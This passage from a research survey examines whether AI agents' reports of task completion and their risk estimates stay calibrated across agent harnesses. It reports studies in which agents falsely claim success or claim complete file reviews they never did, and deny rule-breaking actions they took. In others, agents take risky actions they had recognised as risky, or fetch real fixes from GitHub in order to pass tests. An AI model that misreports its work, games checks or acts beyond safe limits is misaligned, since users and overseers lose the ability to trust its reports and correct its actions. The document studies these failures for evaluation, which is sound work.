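Outside scripted tests, the reliability of a completion report probably depends on what evidence the agent gets about the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench and counted false successes, in which an agent claims completion but the environment shows otherwise. These made up 45% to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also act and can tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work. The tasks differ in other ways, but the pattern fits Astra's tendency to wait for the customer's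 confirmation.

The chance that a report of success is false depends both on how often the agent reports its failures as successes and on how many runs succeed. If an agent correctly reports 80 successes and wrongly reports success on half of 20 failures, 10 of its 90 reports of success are false, or 11%.

A website can mislead an agent that accepts its messages without checking. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 519 tasks, each run on an ordinary copy of a website and on a copy with an added obstacle. Some altered sites showed a message saying a change had been saved when it hadn't, which an agent could discover by reloading the relevant page. Six agents attempted the tasks in browser-use, a harness that gives the model the page as text. They failed 70% of the runs with a false success message,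 and failure rates for individual models ranged from 62% to 94%.

Across all types of obstacle, 54% to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. If each declaration counts as 100% confidence, the agents were overconfident by that many points. These figures come from deliberately altered websites, so they don't apply to ordinary browsing, where forged success messages are rare and an agent that believes the page will usually be right. But most people coped with the obstacles. Their success rate at the first attempt fell by 10 points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with an average fall of 23 points for the six agents on the full set.

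Yin and colleagues also ran three of the models in a second harness, which showed them only screenshots. In the text harness, 75% of failures ended with the agent declaring the run finished although a required change was missing. In the screenshot harness, 57% of failures ended without any declaration, for example because the agent kept repeating the same action. This is probably because agents often got stuck before they could declare anything, rather than because they were more honest about failure, since their success rates on the ordinary websites were 21 to 51 points lower than in the text harness.

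Counting all runs with an obstacle, not only the failed ones, roughly corrects for this. In the text harness, about 67% of these runs failed, so about half of the runs ended in a false declaration. In the screenshot harness, about 88% failed, and at most 43% of the failures ended in a false declaration, which is at most 38% of the runs. The harnesses differ much less by this measure than by the share of failures that ended in a false declaration.

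### When the agent designs its own check

Coding agents often test their work before they report that it is finished, but this helps only if the tests measure what the user asked for. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model Kimi K3 attempted 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 in a harness called openJiuwen. It failed 45 of them. It wrote a final report in 35 of the failed runs, and in all 35 it stated that it had verified every requirement.

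The study doesn't give the number of such reports among the 18 successful runs. There were at most 18, so at most 18 of 53 reports (34%) were correct. A user who treated every report as certainly correct would have been overconfident by at least 66 percentage points.

One task was to build a simulated game console whose video output had to match a reference exactly. The agent had no access to the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console for comparison. It fixed most of the errors, but a small mismatch remained. It then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the console's output, found no difference, and reported a pixel-perfect result. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In DeepSeek's own harness, Kimi also had to invent a test for this task, but it fixed the remaining error and passed.

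openJiuwen asks the model to check all the requirements again before it finishes. This request appeared on 54 of the 63 tasks, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the six pairs of runs in which Li and colleagues compared openJiuwen with the harness PI. In the console task, Kimi spent seven more turns checking and used the same faulty comparison. A harness can therefore add a verification step without making the final report any more trustworthy.

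The number of false reports also depends on how a harness handles runs that get stuck. OpenHands ended 55 runs in the study because the agent repeated the same failed action, and 48 of those were Kimi's. PI sets no default time limit for shell commands, so 34 runs waited for a command that never returned. An agent can't falsely report success if the harness ends its run first. A harness that lets stuck runs continue may produce more false reports and also more successes. Kimi solved 29% of the tasks in openJiuwen, compared with 11% in both OpenHands and PI.

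Success rates in this study differed far more between harnesses than the few percentage points Liu and Han usually found. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks in OpenHands but only 30% in PI. If it had declared every task finished, 43% of its reports would have been false in OpenHands and 70% in PI. The exact figures are uncertain because each of the 63 tasks was run only once, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

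### Claims about work the agent never did

The false reports described so far concern results, which an agent can honestly get wrong. An agent can also misreport its own actions, even though its context contains a record of them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) with OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. They chose collections small enough to fit in each model's context window and asked the agents to explain the scope of their review.

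Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A language model then compared each final report with the list of files the agent had opened. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The second kind is a weaker form of false report, because the agent claimed nothing untrue about its coverage.

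Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but they had warned their users.

GPT-5.6 models in Codex were misleading in 90% to 96% of their incomplete runs. Three Anthropic models and four open-weight models from other developers ran in Claude Code, where their rates ranged from 59% to 85%, so the model matters even within a single harness. But each commercial model ran only in its own developer's harness, so the main results can't show whether the higher rates in Codex come from the harness or from the GPT models.

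A second experiment comes closer to a harness change. Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents, which the main agent starts, or to do everything themselves. They ran each combination of model, task and instruction 20 times, for a total of 1,200 runs. Agents that had to delegate more often opened every file. But among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose in the Claude models and stayed near 100% in the GPT models.

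This doesn't necessarily mean that delegation makes agents less honest, because the two shares come from different sets of runs. In a made-up example, 70 of 100 reviews are incomplete without delegation, and 56 of those (80%) are misleading. With delegation, 40 are incomplete, and 36 of those (90%) are misleading. The share rises, but users receive 20 fewer misleading reports. The experiment does show that a harness with subagents can improve the work without fixing the reports about unfinished work. A main agent may also have less direct evidence about coverage when subagents do the reading. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

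Agents also give false reports of their work in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding-agent sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. Because that figure is a share of misaligned episodes, it doesn't measure how often sessions contain a false report.

### What a false "done" implies about a stated probability

None of these experiments asked the agents for a probability, so they give only indirect evidence about whether numerical confidence is calibrated. A calibrated agent that declared a run finished only when it thought success more likely than failure would be right more than half the time. On the altered websites, agents were right in 15% to 46% of the runs they declared finished. Either they were overconfident or they declared runs finished when they thought failure more likely. They might do the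 latter because an agent may use the completion action to end a run it can't continue. Yin and colleagues count such an ending as a false declaration even if the agent never claims success.

The same ambiguity affects the experiment with the missing tool. When false completion rose from 6% to 64%, the models may have become more confident that the task was finished. They may also have kept the same belief but lowered their threshold for reporting completion, because they had no way to continue. Or they may have answered a different question, taking "completed" to mean that their own part was over. In the last two cases, the models might still have given a low probability, if asked, that the user's whole task was finished.

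A numerical estimate could therefore be more informative than "done", but there is little reason to assume it would be accurate, because the estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected after each run were far too high. OverclaimBench raises a different doubt, about whether agents have read the files they claim to have read. Whether an agent opened a file is a recorded fact, so better estimates of uncertain outcomes won't correct a false claim to have read it.

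StageIF could help separate an agent's confidence that it has finished from the threshold at which it reports completion. Researchers could stop a model at the same point in the same unfinished task, with and without the tool, and ask for both a stage tag and the probability that the user's request is complete. If only the tag changed, the harness would have altered the agent's threshold but not its confidence.

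## Can agents estimate the risk that their actions cause harm?

Language models nearly always call an action dangerous when given a description of it, but they often take the same action when working as agents. Researchers have hardly studied whether models can also estimate the probability of harm reliably. The harness directly affects that probability because it helps determine whether a mistake does damage.

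### One deletion in a sandbox and on a live server

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a large directory that looks unused. In a sandbox, a copy of the machine that the harness discards after the run, nobody loses anything. On a live server, the directory may hold customers' files that a running service still needs. The agent completes the task in both cases because the disk has more free space.

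Three things determine whether the deletion does lasting harm. Let $n$ be the probability that somebody needs the files, $s$ the probability that a check stops the command if they do, and $b$ the probability that somebody can restore the files if it goes through. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) = n\,(1-s)\,(1-b)$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Where the agent deletes the directory | $n$ | $s$ | $b$ | Chance of lasting harm |
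|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Live server, no protection | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Live server, user approves each deletion | 5% | 50% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Live server with backups | 5% | 0% | 90% | 0.5% |

An agent that always answers 5% is right only on the unprotected server. An agent may be able to estimate $n$ from the files, but it can't estimate $s$ or $b$ unless its context contains the approval rules and the state of the backups.

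*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) separates what an action does from conditions such as how many people or files it touches, whether anything can stop it in time, and whether anybody can reverse it. People can easily restore a soft-deleted file, but they can't take back confidential information once it is public. *POLAR* (2026) describes a safety gate that stores reversibility as a property of each tool, because one irreversible call can undo hours of correct work. A harness update that replaced a soft-delete tool with one that deletes permanently would therefore raise the risk even if the agent made the same calls.

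Harm is also rarer than failure, which makes the usual measures less informative. If 1% of runs do harm, an agent that always states a 0% risk has a Brier score of 0.0100, and one that always states 5% has a score of 0.0115. Both are close to a perfect score of 0, even though the first agent never warns of harm and the second overstates the risk fivefold. Checking a claim about rare harm takes far more runs than checking a success rate.

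Reducing harm can lower the success rate. *CASEL* (2026) compared a gate based on uncertainty with one that weighted the chance of failure by its consequences. One measure of harm was 14.75% with the first gate and 7.02% with the second. Task success was 1.79 points lower with the second gate, because a trivial error reduces the success rate as much as a disastrous one.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

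The three tests by Tang and colleagues show how far knowledge of a risk is from avoiding it. They ran agents in ToolEmu, a simulated environment in which a language model makes up the tools' responses, and kept 328 distinct trajectories that contained a risky action. Each trajectory supplied one question for each test:

- Knowledge: the model reads an abstract description, such as an agent deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they matter, and says whether the action is risky.
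- Identification: the model reads the actual trajectory and answers the same question.
- Execution: the model takes over just before the risky action and continues the task. Another language model scores its actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning no risk, counts as a pass.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety prompt | Execution with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
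| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 or V3 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% | 42.1% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
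| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% | not tested | not tested |

(The paper gives two different version numbers for the DeepSeek chat model.)

On average, the models passed 99% of the knowledge tests, 78% of the identification tests and 13% of the execution tests. More capable models did not have a clearly smaller gap between identification and execution.

Every trajectory was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would score 100% in the first two columns, and those scores can't show whether a model can tell a dangerous action from a safe one. The drop from knowledge to identification is more informative, since a tendency to say "yes" would raise both scores equally. In the identification test, though, the model could see what the action led to, which an agent deciding on its next step can't. The execution scores probably exaggerate how often agents act dangerously in ordinary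 work, because each test starts from a situation in which an agent had already gone wrong.

The last two columns are the most relevant to a change of harness. For the eight models with complete results, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 45% when the researchers added safety guidelines to the prompt. It reached 69% with a verifier, in which the same model rewrites the situation in abstract terms and then reviews each proposed action before it runs. The models' weights did not change. An agent that correctly estimated an 86% chance of acting unsafely in these scenarios without the guidelines or the verifier would have been 55 points too high if it gave the same estimate with the verifier.

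### Does recognising a risk change what the agent does?

Shang and colleagues tested 20 newer models. They took 157 recorded agent runs in which harm could arise without an attacker, and edited them into 1,249 test items. In one item, the user has asked for the computer to shut down at midnight, but a video editor is still running and there is a warning about possible data loss. Each model read the run as far as a decision point, then wrote its next thought and action. Three language models judged whether the model treated the risk as a concern in its thought and whether its action was safe.

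In half of the items, the agent could safely do what the user asked. The five frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of these. In the other half, no safe way existed, so the agent had to ask, refuse or suggest something else. The frontier models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of these items, and ordinary open-weight models in 58% to 83%. The next table covers only this second half. Its last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the shares that Shang and colleagues report.

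| Model | Recognised the risk | Unsafe if it recognised the risk | Unsafe if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 13% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 17% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 17% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 85% |

The frontier models usually acted safely when they had recognised the risk, while the two Llama models usually didn't. But recognition may not cause the safer behaviour, because an obvious risk is easier both to name and to avoid. When four models had to act without writing a thought first, on a subset of 150 items, their unsafe rates rose by 0.6 to 10.7 points, much less than the differences in the table. However, a model may notice a risk without writing it down. The judgments of whether a model recognised the risk are also fairly unreliable, since the judges agreed with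 human reviewers in only 68% of the cases used to check them.

A harness can also tell the agent about the risk. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes agents that received predictions of their actions' consequences. On one benchmark, the agents changed 88% to 95% of the actions counted, but safety improved in only 0% to 20% of cases (the two percentages have different denominators). Agents can evidently change their actions in response to a warning without acting more safely. In forecasting, stated probabilities and decisions can also respond differently to the same evidence. When agents in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) received fabricated evidence about unpredictable events, their stated probabilities moved by 3 points and their decisions by 48.

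The AURA-Eval variations closest to a harness change concern oversight. Shang and colleagues removed the opportunity to review or stop an action before it took effect. Across nine models, 45 of the 86 cases in which a model had originally acted safely became unsafe. When they instead increased the number of people or files affected, 14 of 78 initially safe cases became unsafe. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because cases chosen for being safe can only change in one direction, but chance would affect both variations.

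A calibrated agent should state a higher risk when nobody can stop its mistakes. In one example, models recognized the risk less often when the user was unavailable. The user wanted to share a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers with an outside agency, and eight of the nine models held back at first. When the user approved the sharing in advance and said they would be unavailable, all nine shared the file, and seven of the eight that had held back no longer treated it as a concern. The other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still mentioned privacy law. The user's new message also described the contents as "standard marketing contact info", which most models repeated, so the reassuring description may have mattered more than the missing oversight.

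### Letting the agent quit

One simple change to the prompt is to tell the agent that it may quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 model configurations on ToolEmu's 144 scenarios, in which the user's instructions leave out something important. One prompt only mentioned the option to quit. A stronger one required the agent to quit if, for instance, it couldn't rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions. Qwen3-32B rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

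In one example from the paper, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent sends the money to the first one. With the optional prompt, it notices the ambiguity and sends the money anyway. With the stronger prompt, it stops because nobody can reverse the transfer, and asks which address is right.

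The stronger prompt raised the safety score by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The optional prompt raised safety by only 0.17. The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Helpfulness fell more in the six proprietary models, by 0.10 points on average and by 0.31 for GPT-4o.

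Claude could quit most of its tasks and remain about as helpful as before because its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. The score was probably that low because completing an incomplete request by guessing earns little credit. The study didn't include a set of clear, harmless requests, which would be a harder test because quitting them would gain nothing, so helpfulness could fall by much more than 0.03 in everyday use.

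Quitting is also a poor substitute for a risk estimate, because it shows that the agent's concern has crossed some threshold but not how likely the agent thinks harm is. Under the stronger prompt, GPT-5 quit only 12% of the tasks and was nearly as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet, with a score of 2.11, so it must have avoided many risks without quitting.

### The same model in five harnesses

In the ToolEmu and AURA-Eval experiments, language models judged what was harmful. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, counted executed actions instead, in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase European consumer and financial law. The bank's software never blocked a forbidden action, so if the agent called the tool, the action happened. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses:

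- Pipeline: software looks up the relevant facts first, and the model returns a list of actions and a message to the customer.
- Tool loop: the model calls tools one at a time, with the full rule manual in its prompt.
- Search: a tool loop in which the model must search for the rules.
- Long memory: a tool loop with 80 harmless entries of customer history added.
- Reviewer: a tool loop in which the same model approves or blocks each action and message.

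A case counted as correct if the agent neither broke a rule nor failed to do something the rules required.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

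Qwen was the most compliant model with the reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's compliance varied by only 1.9 points across harnesses. The differences between harnesses were statistically significant for Qwen and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, the overall test gave only suggestive evidence that harness effects differ between models (p = 0.07).

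Huyut didn't ask agents for risk estimates but did measure how often they broke rules, which is the rate a calibrated estimate would have to match. Averaged over the models, agents broke a rule in 9.6% of cases in the tool loop, 11.5% with search and 6.4% with the reviewer. An agent that correctly estimated a 9.6% risk in the tool loop and gave the same estimate with the reviewer would overstate the risk by 50%.

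Adjusting the estimate could be difficult. In the search harness, agents broke a rule in 17.1% of cases where the search never returned a relevant section, compared with 10.3% of other cases. An agent that has never seen a rule has little reason to think it will break it. Agents also often miscounted the 14 days within which a customer may withdraw from a loan. The reviewer didn't help with these cases (66.7% were correct with and without it), plausibly because it made the same mistake. A risk estimate from the same model could easily be wrong for the same reason.

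The conversation is also an unreliable record. In 26% of the cases where the agent broke a rule, it told the customer it had not taken the forbidden action. The share was highest, at 41%, in the pipeline, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message and sometimes corrected its date calculation only in the message. The customer's scripted reply assumed that the agent had refused, which may have encouraged some of the denials. Anyone who checked risk estimates against these conversations would count the violations as correct refusals, so an agent that had rightly warned of a high risk would look too pessimistic.

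Other evidence on harnesses and safety is mixed. Huyut cites a study of six models in which the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety, and another that found almost no difference in harmful violations between three coding frameworks. But *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that tool use and limited information both change how often models act harmfully. It also distinguishes models that refuse to do harm from models that never reach a decision. A better harness might help the second kind reach a decision, and so make them more dangerous.

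### Rubric scores and probabilities

ToolEmu's safety score combines likelihood and severity. According to the instructions that Bonagiri and colleagues print, the judge decides whether a bad outcome is "possible" or "likely" and whether it would be mild or severe. An action with no risk scores 3, a possible mild harm scores 2, a likely mild harm or a possible severe harm scores 1, and a likely severe harm scores 0. Deleting the directory on the live server might be rated a "possible severe" risk whether the chance of losing needed files is 1% or 10%. The judge also scores the harm that an action could cause, and no one checks whether that harm occurs.

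To test whether an agent's estimates of harm are calibrated, researchers need a probability from the agent itself, a harm defined in advance, and a record of whether that harm happened. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this for agents' own actions, although a search can easily miss one in such a new literature.

Some studies come close to testing whether agents can estimate the risk of a particular action. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a calibrated risk score, but the score comes from a statistical model fitted to features of the agent's plan, such as whether it contains irreversible steps, rather than from the agent itself. The 428 cases are also synthetic. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models trained into harmful behaviour rated themselves as more harmful, and the ratings tracked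 their outputs. But these ratings describe a general trait, so they wouldn't help anyone decide whether to allow a particular action, such as a deletion.

An agent's confidence in its answer is also a poor substitute for an estimate of harm. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) reports that using agents' calibrated confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. Adding checks while the agent ran reduced them to about 10–13% of the original number. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes using the model's reported confidence more cautiously, as one of several inputs to a separately fitted estimate of whether an action is safe.

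In the most encouraging result, from *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how often another agent would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the panels could see other agents' results on the same benchmark. An agent about to delete a directory seldom has a comparable record of past deletions in its own harness, and it may have an incentive to understate the risk if a high estimate would stop its run.

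## How should one test whether estimates survive a change of harness?

The basic test is to run the same models on the same tasks in both harnesses, ask for a probability of success each time, and check whether the calibration gap differs more between harnesses than between reruns within one harness. The hard part is ruling out causes other than the harness. The design below compares an old harness, A, with a new one, B, on 200 tasks.

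| Condition | Runs of the 200 tasks | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Two models in both harnesses, each twice | 8 | Mistaking noise or one model's quirk for a general harness effect |
| Two models in both harnesses, without the confidence question | 4 | Overlooking an effect of the question on the work |
| Two models in harness B, told what has changed | 2 | Confusing a lack of information with poor judgment |

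The 14 runs come to 2,800 attempts. Both harnesses should have the same step limit and network access, but their other settings should stay as shipped, because the test compares those too. Versions also need to stay fixed. Liu and Han pinned theirs, but their Claude Code runs still span releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. Mixing the runs of A and B in random order keeps a server problem or a silent model update from affecting only one harness.

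Testing one model would be enough to show that a harness change can make estimates miscalibrated. Finding out whether the result is more general takes at least two models, because the direction of a harness effect can depend on the model. One should report each model's results separately, since an average would hide a calibration gap that grows in one model and shrinks in the other.

Liu and Han's results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show why every combination needs a rerun. In the first run on their larger task set, the three harnesses' success rates were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant. If confidence had been the same under both harnesses, anyone who had only the second run would have reported that the harness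 changed the calibration gap by 3.4 points.

### Asking for the estimate

The confidence question should have the same wording in both harnesses. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet answered 100 queries with two versions of the question, with and without web search, and the confidence scores from the two versions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that rewording largely preserves how answers rank by confidence, but it doesn't show that calibration is preserved, because a wording that added 10 points to every score would still give a correlation of 1. The question should also be neutral in tone, since *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised stated confidence. If a harness's own system prompt contains such cues, their influence counts as a harness effect.

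One can measure how much the wording of the confidence question matters by keeping the answer fixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes doing this for trivia questions, asking again for confidence in each original answer with two equivalent prompts. With an agent, one would save the finished trajectory and ask about it with each wording. If the average confidence differs by 6 points between the two wordings, a 6-point difference between harnesses that phrase the question differently could come from the wording alone.

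The format is harder to keep constant. An agent could give its estimate in a field of a tool call, in a tag at the end of a message, or in reply to a separate request. A harness with only a shell tool may have no suitable field, so a separate request is the easiest format to use in both harnesses. Ideally, the researcher makes the request in a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy, so that the answer never enters the original run. Some closed products may not allow this.

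The timing of a confidence request can matter even more than its wording. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step as they did web research and answered expert-level questions. Average AUROC was 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 at 90%, then jumped to 0.85 at the last step. They attribute the jump to changes of direction, since an agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor predictor of whether its final answer is correct if it later abandons that line. A harness that collected confidence just before the final answer would therefore make the agent look much worse at judging itself than one that collected it just after.

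Counting steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because a step can mean different things in different harnesses. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made an average of 141 model calls in mini-SWE-agent and 88 in OpenCode. An estimate at step 50 would therefore come about a third of the way through an average mini-SWE-agent run and more than halfway through an average OpenCode run. The main comparison should use estimates from before the first action and after the last one. Estimates at fixed steps in between are useful for a monitor that has to act during the run, but they need a separate analysis.

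Comparing runs with and without the confidence question shows whether asking it changes how the agent does the task. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, removing the question left accuracy unchanged on eight tasks, although it slightly changed the internal probabilities of models without instruction training. Those tasks needed only a single answer, so an agent that has to report its confidence 50 times could be affected more. The small drop in success that Matsnev found doesn't rule that out. If the question lowers success by 4 points in harness B but not in harness A, 4 points of the apparent harness effect come from the question. If the question goes only to a discarded copy, it can't affect the run, and the runs without the question can serve as additional reruns.

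### Telling the agent what has changed

In the main condition, the agent learns about harness B only from what B normally puts in the context. In the third condition, the agent also gets a note listing the relevant facts, for example that B cuts off responses after 32,000 tokens or has no test runner. The note shouldn't include whether B is better or worse, because that would give the agent part of the estimate it is supposed to make. Adding a neutral note of similar length to the main runs prevents the extra text itself from causing a difference between the conditions.

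If the gap grows in the main runs but not in the runs with the note, the agent could judge its chances but lacked the information in the note, and the developer can fix that by disclosing it. If the gap grows equally in both, disclosure doesn't help. The note may also change how the agent works, since an agent that knows about the cap might write shorter responses and succeed more often. Testers should therefore compare its estimates with outcomes from the same condition.

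### Outcomes and missing answers

The scorer should run after the agent has stopped, using tests that the agent couldn't read or edit. Instructions are not enough to keep the agent away from the answers. Liu and Han found that agents had fetched the real fixes from GitHub, so they enforced the offline rule through the network instead of the prompt. Claude models had fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, far less often than the DeepSeek and Qwen models. If only one of the two harnesses had web access, this leak would look like a harness effect that depends on the model.

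An independent scorer can still be wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, automatic matching marked 86% of DeepSeek Flash's answers and 88% of Claude Sonnet 5's as correct. After an audit corrected seven wrongly rejected answers and removed a disputed question, the figures were 90.9% and 91.9%. Without the audit, both models would have looked 4 to 5 points more overconfident. Scoring errors of the same size in both harnesses cancel out when the two harnesses' gaps between confidence and accuracy are subtracted, but a scorer that rejects a particular answer format could easily lower measured accuracy in only one harness. A person should therefore check a sample of outcomes from each harness without knowing the harness or the agent's stated confidence.

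A test should also record missing estimates separately. Wang and colleagues distinguish between acting when a report is due, omitting the report, reporting in the wrong format and reporting the wrong thing. Without such a record, a change of format, such as the wrapper around GPT-6 Astra's replies in their tests, could be mistaken for a change in judgment.

Dropping runs without an estimate can hide overconfidence. Suppose that 100 of 200 runs in B succeed, but 40 runs hit a limit before the final question and 38 of those fail. The other 160 have a mean confidence of 70% and a success rate of 61%, which suggests a gap of 9 points. If the agent would also have stated 70% in the 40 runs without an estimate, the true gap is 20 points. Since nobody knows what it would have stated, the gap can only be given as a range, from 6 points if every missing estimate is set to 0% to 26 points if every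 one is set to 100%. Asking for estimates before the run avoids this problem, because the agent can't have hit a limit yet.

Researchers should count runs that hit a limit as they would any other run, because the limit is part of the harness, but they should exclude runs lost to a server failure. Liu and Han follow both rules. Researchers must also turn off any gate that stops a run when confidence is low. Otherwise, as Lin and colleagues warn, the estimates will determine which outcomes the researcher sees.

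### The analysis

For every combination of model and harness, one reports the gap, the Brier score and the AUROC. The main result is the paired change in the gap. For task $i$, average the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome $y$ over the two runs in each harness, and compute

$$d_i = (\bar{c}_{i,B} - \bar{y}_{i,B}) - (\bar{c}_{i,A} - \bar{y}_{i,A})$$

The mean of $d_i$ over all tasks is the change in the gap. Comparing each task with itself removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

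A bootstrap shows how uncertain the result is. One draws 200 tasks at random from the 200, allowing repeats, recomputes the mean, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these means form the interval. All runs and estimates for a task must stay together in each draw, because treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Lin and colleagues resample whole trajectories for the same reason. The same draws also give intervals for the changes in Brier score and AUROC.

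This interval already allows for random reversals on individual tasks. The reruns add a check for anything that shifts a whole run, such as an overloaded server. One makes this check by applying the same formula to two runs in harness A.

To show that estimates survived a change of harness, the whole 90% interval for the difference must fall within a set margin, such as 5 points. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect a change. Liu and Han first set their margin at 10 points and tightened it to 5 after the larger set of runs. It is better to choose both the margin and the one comparison that will decide the result beforehand. Lin and colleagues calculated 12 differences in one experiment, and the two that supported their interpretation were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

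One should group estimates made during a run by step number rather than by the fraction of the run completed. Nobody knows that fraction until the run ends, and grouping by it can reverse the result. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 points at the first step but looked overconfident in the group of estimates from the first quarter of a run. That group contained mostly the opening steps of a few long runs, which usually failed. One should also report how many runs reach each checkpoint, and compare results on tasks whose runs reach that checkpoint under both harnesses.

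### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose one model states its confidence before attempting each of 200 repairs. In harness A, its estimates are perfectly calibrated. Harness B lacks a test runner, and there the model lowers every estimate by 5 points. The numbers are invented, and the example uses a single run in each harness for simplicity.

| Tasks | Stated in A | Succeeded in A | Stated in B | Succeeded in B |
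|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 72 (90%) | 85% | 64 (80%) |
| 60 | 70% | 42 (70%) | 65% | 30 (50%) |
| 60 | 40% | 24 (40%) | 35% | 14 (23%) |

| Measure | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 69% | 64% |
| Success rate | 69% | 54% |
| Gap | 0 | +10 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.205 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The agent lowered its confidence, but not by enough. Success fell by 15 points and confidence by 5, so the gap between them grew by 10.

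The uncertainty depends on which outcomes changed. If 36 tasks succeeded only in A and 6 only in B, the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from about 4 to 16 points. When the agent is rerun in A, 26 outcomes reverse, but it solves 140 tasks instead of 138, so with the same stated confidence the gap changes by −1 point (interval −6 to +4). The shift in B is therefore much larger than the shift from repeating the run in A, although it could be as small as 4 points.

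The ranking is as good in B as in A, so someone who reviews the least confident patches first can continue to do so. But a rule that accepts every patch with at least 60% confidence accepts the same 140 patches in both harnesses, and 26 of them are faulty in A but 46 in B. Reporting only AUROC would have hidden this increase.

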